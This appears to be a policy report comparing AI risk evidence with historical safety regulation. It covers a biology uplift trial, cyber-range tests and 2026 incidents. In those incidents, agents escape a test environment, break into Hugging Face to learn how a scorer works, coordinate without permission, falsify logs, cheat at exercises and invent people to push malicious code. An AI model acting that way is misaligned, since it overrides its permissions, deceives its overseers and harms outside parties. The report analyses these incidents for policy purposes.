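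The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not language models. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each person was in.

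The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. Of the people who had them, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to a more than twofold improvement. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the one they had planned,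 which is a reason to treat the 1.4 with some caution.

So few people finished the tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. They later calculated that if models had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI fails to help novices, though it is reasonable to conclude that a very large effect in mid-2025 is unlikely.

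The participants' models included o3, which had done as well as expert virologists on a written test. But in the laboratory the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't tell. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, participants with models found them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that they were missing out.

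The trial can also be compared with GovAI's bioterrorism scenario, which assumed a 10-point rise in the share of undergraduates able to make a complex virus. By a rough calculation, the trial's figures are compatible with anything from a 10-point fall in the completion rate to a 7-point rise, so mid-2025 models probably fell short of the scenario, at least for novices with eight weeks to work.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. But an attacker today would also have newer models and perhaps more practice in using them, which is why Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

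### Why help for experts would not contradict the trial

AI companies publish their own judgements of a new model's dangers in documents called system cards. If a developer wrote in one that its model could substantially help trained biologists, this would not contradict the trial's results, because the trial studied different people.

Hong and colleagues explain that training might matter because an expert can recognise a wrong answer, discard it and ask a better question, whereas a novice may spend a week on the same answer. They suggest this could be why their results differ from recent demonstrations in which AI systems sped up the work of trained researchers.

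The models may also differ, since a system card published in 2026 describes a model that the participants in 2025 never used. Developers also often take precautions on weaker evidence than a trial would need to report an effect. Several did so in 2025 when they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The trial's results don't rule out such help either, since its estimate for a typical task ranges up to 2.62.

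Novices and experts pose different problems for a legislator. If models could reliably guide novices, many more people could attempt an attack. Helping experts would add few attackers, but it might let a small number of skilled people do something they otherwise couldn't. A trial on undergraduates gives almost no information about the danger from experts, and outsiders can't judge a developer's view of that danger without seeing the tests behind it.

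The defences in the two cases overlap, because an expert also needs materials and equipment. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that access to information might not be the main obstacle to a biological attack and that the best place to intervene might be later in the process. Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo made a similar argument when they asked for controls on physical tools instead of SB 1047. The trial gives this argument some support, since most novices couldn't complete the work even with plenty of information. But it didn't test how well controls on materials would hold, because the participants didn't have to get past any.

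### Cyber misuse: what the network tests showed

The early steps are much easier to complete for cyberattacks because criminals and governments already break into computer networks, and police, insurers and security companies have records of how they do it. That is why researchers could build quantitative models of cyber risk before comparable ones for epidemics. Determining what AI adds to the risk is harder.

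Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied this with "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to take over by itself. In the range called The Last Ones, an attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. In May, AISI reported the first success on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range, with stronger security and no route that the designers had left open on purpose.

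| 2026 | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
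| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

At least two companies had built models with roughly the same cyber ability, Mythos and GPT-5.5. This makes Mythos less exceptional but no less dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some people had thought the alarm about Mythos exaggerated, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. AISI's figures partly support that comparison, since GPT-5.5 equalled the first version of Mythos on The Last Ones.

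The tests also left out much of what protects a real company. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, and nobody responded to the intrusion. The network was small, with no employees or cloud services, and the models only had to obtain one administrator's credentials. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit the public versions, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

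Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The lack of defenders in the test is little reassurance for a company with weak security and no overnight monitoring.

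*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, provides some separate evidence about evasion. On a set of short challenges, the model scored 100 per cent for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52 per cent for avoiding detection, compared with 51 per cent for the older model. On these challenges, the newer model was much better at breaking in but hardly any better at going unnoticed, the skill that live defenders would test.

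Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI places the same model in its "Critical" category for cyber risk, meaning that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The two judgements are compatible if "many well-protected systems" excludes the best protected ones, though neither organisation defines that boundary precisely.

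An attacker also has to obtain a capable model. Companies can monitor the models on their own servers, but nobody monitors an open model on a criminal's computer. In 2025, open models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones on AISI's cyber tests. AISI found a narrower gap in later tests, though it cautions that open models may not match the more recent gains by Mythos and GPT-5.5. If they do keep pace, a test of today's best closed model also roughly indicates what criminals could run themselves within a year.

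Defenders can use the same tools. AISI reports that in two weeks its staff used frontier models to find and fix several real faults in their own research platform, including one that had let an attacker impersonate other users. Haigh's advice to companies was mostly old, such as repairing faults quickly and disconnecting systems that don't need the internet. These defences are available, but each organisation has to put them in place, and many are slow to do so. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 assumptions now look doubtful. The models' cyber abilities have changed dramatically, and whether defenders keep the advantage depends on who gets the best models first and how quickly they act.

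The threat model for cyber misuse is fairly complete, except that it leaves out how a security team would respond. The tests show what a model can do when someone directs it at a network, but not how many people will direct one at a hospital or how often the hospital will notice in time.

### Loss of control: the links that people have observed

For an AI system to cause a catastrophe by itself, roughly the following would have to happen. An agent, meaning an AI system that works through a task without step-by-step direction, would pursue its task in ways its operators didn't intend. It would act on systems it had no permission to use, and perhaps deceive people about what it was doing. It would then keep going after people tried to stop it, and gain enough access or resources to do enormous damage.

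Several incidents in 2026 showed that the early part of this can happen. The largest began in July, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. Its agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR (which studies the risks of frontier models) and one from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

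The agents seem to have wanted higher scores. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. METR found that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that this was outside their assignment, but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, though in the cases METR saw, they were trying to deceive the scorer, not a person.

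An agent did try to deceive people in a smaller incident at AISI later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

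AISI also mentions incidents that Anthropic had reported. In October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) called AISI's own incident "one of several across the sector".

These reports are good evidence that agents can exceed their instructions and reach outside systems. They also show that agents may cooperate without permission and lie to people to finish a task. Two links in the threat model are still conjecture, because no report describes an agent that kept operating after everyone responsible had tried to shut it down, or one that did harm on the scale that the bills before Congress address.

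There is even some evidence against them. Once OpenAI realised what was happening, it ended the tests, removed the agents' accounts and, by 25 July, had stopped running the main model involved. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of its first alert. It is reassuring that people could stop the agents, but OpenAI took a long time to see the need. An alarm had sounded in late June, when agents in an earlier test were already misbehaving, and the staff on duty decided that they didn't need to stop the test. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI connected its own agents with it only on 20 July.

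The incidents also support a fairly modest version of the threat model, in which an agent does damage by pursuing its task too persistently. They give little support to the idea of an AI system that seeks power for its own sake. The modest version might still be dangerous, since a hospital that loses its computers is harmed just as much if the agent was only trying to score well on its task.

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy cyber range, yet it was one of the two models that took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. It had help from many other agents and from a more capable internal model, which did most of the work. Even so, a model's failure in a simulated network is weak evidence that real networks are safe from it.

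### Why the incidents give no rate of catastrophe

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an "outlier scenario", caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. It also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. This evidence is relevant, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in the outlier explanation. Similar events at other organisations make that explanation less convincing, although they also happened in tests with some safeguards off. METR can't determine whether the attack was an outlier, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behaviour.

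AISI's figures look more like a rate. Agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. But nine of those 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which misbehaved in about 1 in 5 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models in none. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without breaking the rules. AISI says it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is" in other settings.

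A lower rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use could still mean many incidents. Suppose safeguards reduce one kind of misbehaviour from 1 run in 10 to 1 in 1,000. If people start a million runs a day, it will still happen a thousand times a day. Whether that matters depends on what the agents do, and most of the incidents might be trivial.

Researchers can measure narrow kinds of misbehaviour quite well. In another set of AISI tests, all five models tried to cheat at hacking exercises, and GPT-5.4 did so about 14 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. To turn a cheating rate into a probability of catastrophe, researchers would also need to know how often cheating leads to a break-in, how often a break-in goes unnoticed, and how often an unnoticed agent could do irreversible damage.

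The lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't supply those figures. If there had been five separate incidents and none had ended in disaster, that record would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with a chance of disaster per incident of anywhere from zero to about 45 per cent. It therefore couldn't show that the danger is tiny or that it is large.

In the village below the dam, the equivalent would be a spillway gate that jammed during a drill. The county would know that the gate can jam, and should repair it. It still wouldn't know how often the gate jams in a storm, or whether the bank would hold if water came over the top.

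Investigators could learn more about the early links if they had more access. The Decoder reports that METR thinks they would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data to see how often similar things had happened before. They could then estimate how often agents exceed their instructions, but not how often the later links occur, because nobody has seen those happen.

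### The risks compared

Cyber misuse has the most developed of these threat models. Novices and experts have separate rows in the biology entries because findings about novices are weak evidence about experts.

| Risk | State of the threat model | State of the numbers | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse by novices | Clear route, with one large trial of the laboratory work | About 1.4 times the success rate per task (0.74 to 2.62) with mid-2025 models; estimates of epidemics only under assumed abilities | Whether newer models can guide untrained people through the physical work, including getting materials |
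| Biological misuse by trained people | Plausible, but outsiders can check little of it | No measured effect comparable to the trial by Hong and colleagues | How much a model adds to what an expert can already do |
| Cyber misuse | Mostly complete, with known attackers, past attacks and repeated tests | Yearly damage known to within a factor of several; success rates in simulated networks | Whether models can evade or outpace live defenders |
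| Loss of control | Early links observed in several incidents; later links conjectured | Rates of misbehaviour in particular tests; no rate of catastrophe | Whether an agent could keep going after people tried to stop it |

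## Did other safety regimes wait for quantified risks?

The US government licensed nuclear power stations for about two decades before anyone had a method for estimating the chance of a serious accident. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) restricted gene-splicing experiments before any had harmed anyone. Officials who limited lead in petrol and benzene in workplaces knew that both were poisonous, but companies took them to court for acting without enough evidence about low doses. In most of these cases, a quantified risk estimate came years after the first rule, if it came at all.

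### Nuclear power stations

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began licensing US power reactors in the 1950s with no way to calculate how likely a dangerous accident was. The law required "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and Congress left the commission to decide what that meant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in the 1970s. According to its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the AEC told Congress in 1956 that it had to recognise every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, make those accidents acceptably unlikely, and protect people if one happened anyway.

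Engineers knew how a reactor could hurt people. Its radioactive core keeps giving off heat after shutdown, so without cooling water it can melt and release radioactive material. But engineers didn't have enough operating records to say how often pipes, pumps and operators would fail. The US Atomic Energy Commission therefore assumed a bad accident had happened and asked whether the plant would still protect the public.

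*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) describes how this worked by the late 1950s. AEC staff chose a "maximum credible accident", the worst they thought could happen, such as a sudden break in a main cooling pipe followed by a failure of the emergency cooling. The applicant had to show that a strong, almost gastight building around the reactor would contain the radiation. The closer the site was to a town, the more safeguards the AEC wanted. It also required backup pumps, two independent power supplies from outside the plant, and parts that could withstand more heat and pressure than expected.

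The staff used their judgement of what was credible instead of a probability. For example, they left out a failure of the vessel that holds the core because they thought it was not credible, and they gave no figure.

This approach became harder to use as reactors grew. The largest reactor operating in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts, but in 1966 power companies ordered 21 that were six times as powerful. The AEC could no longer be sure that the building would hold if the core of one of these melted. From 1967 it relied more on preventing accidents, so its staff had to consider every credible cause of one, and somebody could always suggest another. Morone and Woodhouse report that a reactor due to open in the early 1970s took about 3.5 hours of labour per kilowatt to build, compared with 8.5 hours for one due in the early 1980s. Design changes meant to make accidents less likely caused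 part of this increase. The industry complained that its reactors had already been safe enough, but nobody could show whether it was right without an agreed risk threshold.

### The first reactor probabilities

The AEC wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely, and it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate how unlikely. Rasmussen planned to trace the chains of failures that could lead to an accident, calculate the chance of each chain from records of how often the parts failed, and add up the results. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, met him in 1972 and liked the plan, but wondered whether they dared try it before they really knew how, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

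The study, known as WASH-1400, came out in 1975. Critics attacked it so fiercely that the NRC disavowed its executive summary. The NRC says the study seemed likely to become irrelevant until a major reactor accident renewed interest in it.

That accident happened in March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers accidentally shut off the water in one of the reactor's two cooling loops. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, while the control-room instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and turned off the emergency supply. They took more than two hours to discover their mistake. By then much of the core had overheated, and a large part of it later shattered.

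The building trapped most of the radioactive material that escaped from the fuel. Morone and Woodhouse report that people living within fifty miles received an average dose of less than 1 per cent of their annual dose from natural sources. This is good evidence for the old design rules. The AEC had required such buildings mainly because it feared broken pipes, but the building also protected people from a combination of a stuck valve and human errors that nobody had predicted.

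The accident also exposed a weakness in those rules. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, whereas WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The study's probabilities were rough, but they would have pointed regulators to the larger sources of risk.

The NRC adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. If 1 in 2,000 people die in accidents each year, a reactor should add an annual risk of no more than 1 in 2 million. The NRC set a similar goal for cancer among people within ten miles. It uses the goals to judge whether its rules are strict enough. They do not replace the rules, and the NRC said they should not be the only basis for a licensing decision.

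The earlier 1983 version of the goals left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the NRC had no basis for measuring those risks, though it still intended to keep them very low. Terrorists who use AI pose a similar problem, so even the nuclear industry, which has the most experience with probabilities, has no ready method for estimating that danger.

### Chauncey Starr's thresholds

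Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer who thought that society rather than experts should decide how much risk to tolerate, proposed his own figures in 1981. He then worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry. He suggested that a nuclear plant should never expose anyone to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, which he considered similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. He wanted designers to aim far lower, at about one-hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. The gap would allow for errors in the estimates.

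The lower figure is unclear. The NRC's history and Khlaaf and Myers West each give it as both 10⁻⁸ and 0.1 deaths per million people per year, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 deaths per million. Starr's margin for error was therefore a factor of either 1,000 or 10,000. Either margin would allow for a lot of uncertainty, but many reactors could fall within it, and regulators would still have to decide what to do about them.

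Starr also expected power station owners to prevent many accidents, because an accident can ruin an expensive plant. He wanted the regulator to set rules for measures that protect the public but not the plant, such as remote sites and containment buildings. His reasoning doesn't depend on a probability, and it would apply to any industry where companies pay for precautions that mainly benefit other people.

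### Gene splicing

In February 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, the new technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. They worried that experiments might spread antibiotic resistance or enable bacteria to infect new hosts. Others later raised the possibility of gut bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses. Nobody had become ill from such an experiment. In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines for the researchers it funded. The guidelines banned some experiments and allowed others only behind physical barriers and with weakened organisms unlikely to survive outside a laboratory.

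The feared disaster had several steps. An altered organism would have to escape and establish itself in people or elsewhere in nature, and perhaps pass its new genes to other organisms. The genes would also have to make it dangerous. Morone and Woodhouse describe how researchers tested these steps, mostly with a laboratory strain of bacteria called *E. coli* K-12:

- Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the bacteria, all of which died within a few days.
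- Over two years, researchers never found the strain in stool samples from 64 laboratory workers who handled it with ordinary precautions.
- Of almost 4,000 infections that people had caught in laboratories, only two involved any kind of *E. coli*, and neither spread to anyone else.
- Scientists tried to create a dangerous organism on purpose by putting the DNA of a virus into the bacteria and giving them to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so much less often than the virus alone.

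The results left some cause for concern. Critics pointed out that the one infection in mice had occurred by a route that did not exist before gene splicing. Hamsters developed tumours when researchers inserted two copies of a virus at once, which could happen by accident. People taking antibiotics were more likely to carry the bacteria. But most scientists concluded that they had overestimated the danger. The NIH relaxed the rules for K-12 in 1978, exempted most experiments with it in 1981, and by spring 1982 no longer banned any type of experiment.

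Many of the original restrictions turned out to be unnecessary, and they delayed some research. They were still reasonable in 1976, when most scientists said they didn't know the answers. The NIH could also change its guidelines as evidence arrived, without needing a new law from Congress. The clean record since then doesn't prove that the guidelines prevented a disaster, because the tests suggest that most of the danger never existed.

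### A rule that was too strict

Some early rules stayed in force long after the evidence stopped supporting them. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney clause, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. A complete ban was understandable, because scientists could not yet say what dose was safe. But the clause barred officials from approving an additive even if they later learned that its risk was tiny.

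As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, the clause came to cover risks that hardly anyone thought worth preventing. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin, partly because of the clause, after rats that ate very large amounts developed bladder tumours. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Researchers later found that the tumours came from a process that didn't apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. Congress had already exempted pesticide residues from the clause in 1996, 38 years after passing it.

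*Risk within Reason* argues that society gives too much weight to trace carcinogens and to risks from frontier technologies whose size is hard to estimate, and too little to familiar dangers such as driving and a bad diet. It adds that people are likely to demand extravagant protection when somebody else pays for it.

The saccharin case supports this argument, but the NIH guidelines show that an early rule doesn't have to be permanent. Congress in 1958 and the NIH in 1976 both acted without knowing the size of the risk. Congress's more serious mistake was to write a rule that officials could not adjust when they learned more.

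### Leaded petrol

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. By the 1970s the dispute was over whether lead from car exhausts harmed people, who also took in lead from food, water and old paint. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages.

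Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, and several other companies challenged the rule in court. A panel of judges ruled for the companies, but the full court reheard the case and upheld the rule in 1976, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The majority wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency* that agencies like the EPA must deal with conflicting evidence and sometimes with "little or no evidence at all". The EPA had considerably more evidence than that, with studies of lead in people's blood and of how lead from exhausts reached them, although scientists disagreed about what the studies meant.

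The majority held that the EPA could find a danger without proving that lead from cars had already injured anyone. A less likely harm could also justify a rule if it was severe enough. Judge Wilkey, dissenting with two colleagues, noted that the rule would cut the average lead content of gasoline to half a gram per gallon by 1979.

Later evidence strongly supported the EPA. Between 1976 and 1980, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, roughly in step with the use of lead in petrol.

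Refiners replaced lead with MTBE, an additive that reduced smog but caused other damage. By the end of the 1990s, it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the country, as McGarity (2019) recounts in *MTBE*. He identifies five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced the damage. A regulator who removes one hazard also needs to ask what companies will use instead, though this doesn't mean that the EPA should have left lead in petrol.

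### The benzene case

Benzene is a chemical found in petrol and used to make plastics and rubber. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had linked benzene to leukaemia, but mainly at much higher concentrations, and OSHA had little direct evidence of harm at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to assume that no amount of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that companies could feasibly meet.

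The Supreme Court set aside OSHA's benzene limit of 1 part per million in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice Stevens (1980) wrote that OSHA first had to find that the existing limit of 10 parts per million left workers with a significant risk, which it had not done. OSHA had asked the public whether companies could achieve the new limit, but not whether the existing one was dangerous. It estimated that the new limit would require about $266 million of investment and reduce exposure for only 35,000 workers.

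Stevens gave two examples to show what he meant by a significant risk. If a drink of chlorinated water had a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour that contained 2 per cent benzene had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between those two odds, which differ by a factor of a million.

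He also wrote that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA didn't have to calculate an exact probability or wait for workers to die. It could rely on the best available evidence and make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. But it had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

These statements have limited authority. Five justices voted to set the limit aside, but only three, including Stevens, signed the part of the opinion that contains the two examples and the "straitjacket" remark. William Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, thought Congress had unlawfully left too much of the decision to OSHA.

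OSHA might have won if it had argued that the industry's own estimate justified a stricter limit. A witness for the industry had calculated that benzene at existing levels would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is a risk of about 1 in 2,000 for each worker, half the level that Stevens thought a reasonable person might consider significant. Instead, OSHA rejected the estimate and said that the benefits could not be quantified precisely. It later made its own estimates of the leukaemia risk and, in 1987, adopted the limit of 1 part per million again. Requiring a finding therefore gave the rule a better foundation, but workers waited another seven years for the stricter limit.

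### Why the two agencies fared differently

Much of the difference between the cases comes from what Congress had written. The test under the Clean Air Act was whether emissions would "endanger" people, which requires a prediction. Congress had also deleted a proposed requirement for factual findings, and it had lead in mind from the start. During the debate, Representative Staggers assured a colleague that the law would let the government order lead removed from petrol, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (2011).

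The Occupational Safety and Health Act allowed standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe or healthful workplaces. Stevens took "safe" to mean free of significant risk rather than free of all risk. Another part of the Act required OSHA to protect every worker from serious harm as far as feasible, and OSHA thought this justified the lowest achievable limit. Stevens disagreed, in part because members of Congress had repeatedly worried about giving the agency too much power over industry.

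The agencies also argued differently. The EPA tried to show that lead from cars was dangerous at the levels people encountered, while OSHA argued that it didn't need to show this for benzene. A court could consistently accept the EPA's uncertain evidence and reject OSHA's presumption.

Congress could have put the burden of proof on companies instead. Stevens pointed out that it had done so in some other laws on toxic substances, by making the opponents of a rule prove that a substance was safe. A legislature can therefore choose the evidential standard, but if it words the law vaguely, judges may end up making that choice.

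Stevens also accepted monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to levels below a limit. The results would show whether the limit was too high, and employers could move unusually sensitive workers before they suffered permanent damage.

This distinction later mattered for cottonseed mills. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, there wasn't enough evidence that lower dust limits would substantially reduce a significant risk there. But the medical experts unanimously recommended regular health checks to protect sensitive workers and to find out how large the risk was. OSHA required the checks without lowering the limits, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision.

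### The precautionary principle in law

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

This wording is more modest than many of the principle's supporters and critics suggest. It applies to the environment, requires a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and supports only cost-effective measures. It rules out one excuse for delay but doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The declaration also isn't a binding treaty.

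European judges had to be more specific in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). In 1998 the EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, the manufacturer, argued that nobody had shown this was happening to a dangerous extent, and an EU scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health.

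The court upheld the ban. It held that EU institutions could act before scientists had fully demonstrated a risk, but could not act on a "purely hypothetical" one. The institutions needed a scientific assessment, and the data available at the time had to adequately support the existence of the risk. They could depart from their committee's advice if they gave scientific reasons. Researchers already knew that bacteria could become resistant and pass the resistance on, but were uncertain how often this would happen and how much it would harm patients.

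International trade law has a more practical compromise. The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, normally requires a government to have sufficient scientific evidence for a restriction. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a government to adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has, but the government must seek the evidence needed for a better assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time.

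Japan lost a case under this article in 1999. To keep out the codling moth, an insect pest, it required exporters to test their treatment separately on each variety of certain fruits. Uncertainty justified at most a temporary rule while Japan sought the information needed to decide whether the separate tests were necessary, and the WTO's appeal judges found that Japan hadn't tried to obtain it.

None of these texts was written for AI safety. If European judges applied the *Pfizer* test to AI, they would probably find enough support for rules against AI-assisted cyberattacks, which have already happened. A rule based only on the fear that a future system might seek power for its own sake would be harder to defend. A rule requiring developers to contain their agents during tests would fall in between, but the break-in at Hugging Face would strongly support it.

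### How far do these cases apply to AI?

The most obvious difference is that people understood how the older hazards caused harm. Toxicologists knew what lead does to the body, and engineers knew why an uncooled core melts, but they didn't know how much lead was harmful or how often a core would melt. AI-assisted cyberattacks are fairly similar, since people understand how a break-in can shut down a hospital's computers. The comparison is much weaker for loss of control, where researchers have seen only the early steps.

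Estimates can be badly wrong when scientists are unsure of the mechanism. In the early 1970s, Americans debated whether to build a fleet of supersonic airliners. Morone and Woodhouse describe one study predicting that the exhaust would have an insignificant effect on the ozone layer, and a revised estimate by a Boeing scientist of a 3.8 per cent loss. The chemist Harold Johnston then calculated that 500 aircraft could destroy up to half of the ozone layer. He thought the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust were far more harmful than the water vapour that had mainly worried others. If the government had waited for an estimate in 1970, it might have been reassured by one based on the wrong gas.

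Gene splicing is the closest of these cases to loss of control, because biologists were also worried about a chain of events that nobody had seen. But they could test the links cheaply, and could try to create the worst organism inside a secure laboratory. Nobody can run a similar test of a full-sized reactor melting down near a city. Morone and Woodhouse think this difference is why the argument about gene splicing faded while the one about reactors continued.

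Some AI risks resemble gene splicing in this respect. Researchers can measure whether a model helps novices with laboratory work or breaks into a simulated network, but they can't safely test whether a very capable system, with access to real infrastructure, would resist every attempt to stop it. AI test results also go out of date faster. *E. coli* K-12 was much the same organism in 1982 as in 1976, so a reassuring result stayed useful. By contrast, developers release new AI models every few months, and a test of last year's model may be a poor guide to the next one.

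It is also hard to find an equivalent of the reactor's containment building for AI agents. The closest is probably an isolated test environment, and OpenAI's agents got out of theirs in July 2026. That is a reason to build better test environments, and to doubt that AI developers can already protect people from unexpected failures as well as the builders of Three Mile Island did.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject a different nuclear comparison, between AI and nuclear weapons. They argue that AI is a tool for automating tasks and supporting decisions, not a weapon in itself, and that it has no clear record of military success. Their objection applies mainly to people who invoke an arms race to justify rapid deployment. It is weaker against a comparison with reactor licensing, because the safety standards they defend grew out of nuclear work.

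*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts historical comparisons as evidence for policy, along with experiments, models and simulations. The cases in this section show that governments sometimes regulate before they can quantify a risk. They can't show how often early rules turn out to be worthwhile, because people choose their examples selectively. Supporters of early rules cite leaded petrol, while opponents cite saccharin. Hardly anyone writes about dangers that people feared and governments ignored, but that turned out not to exist.

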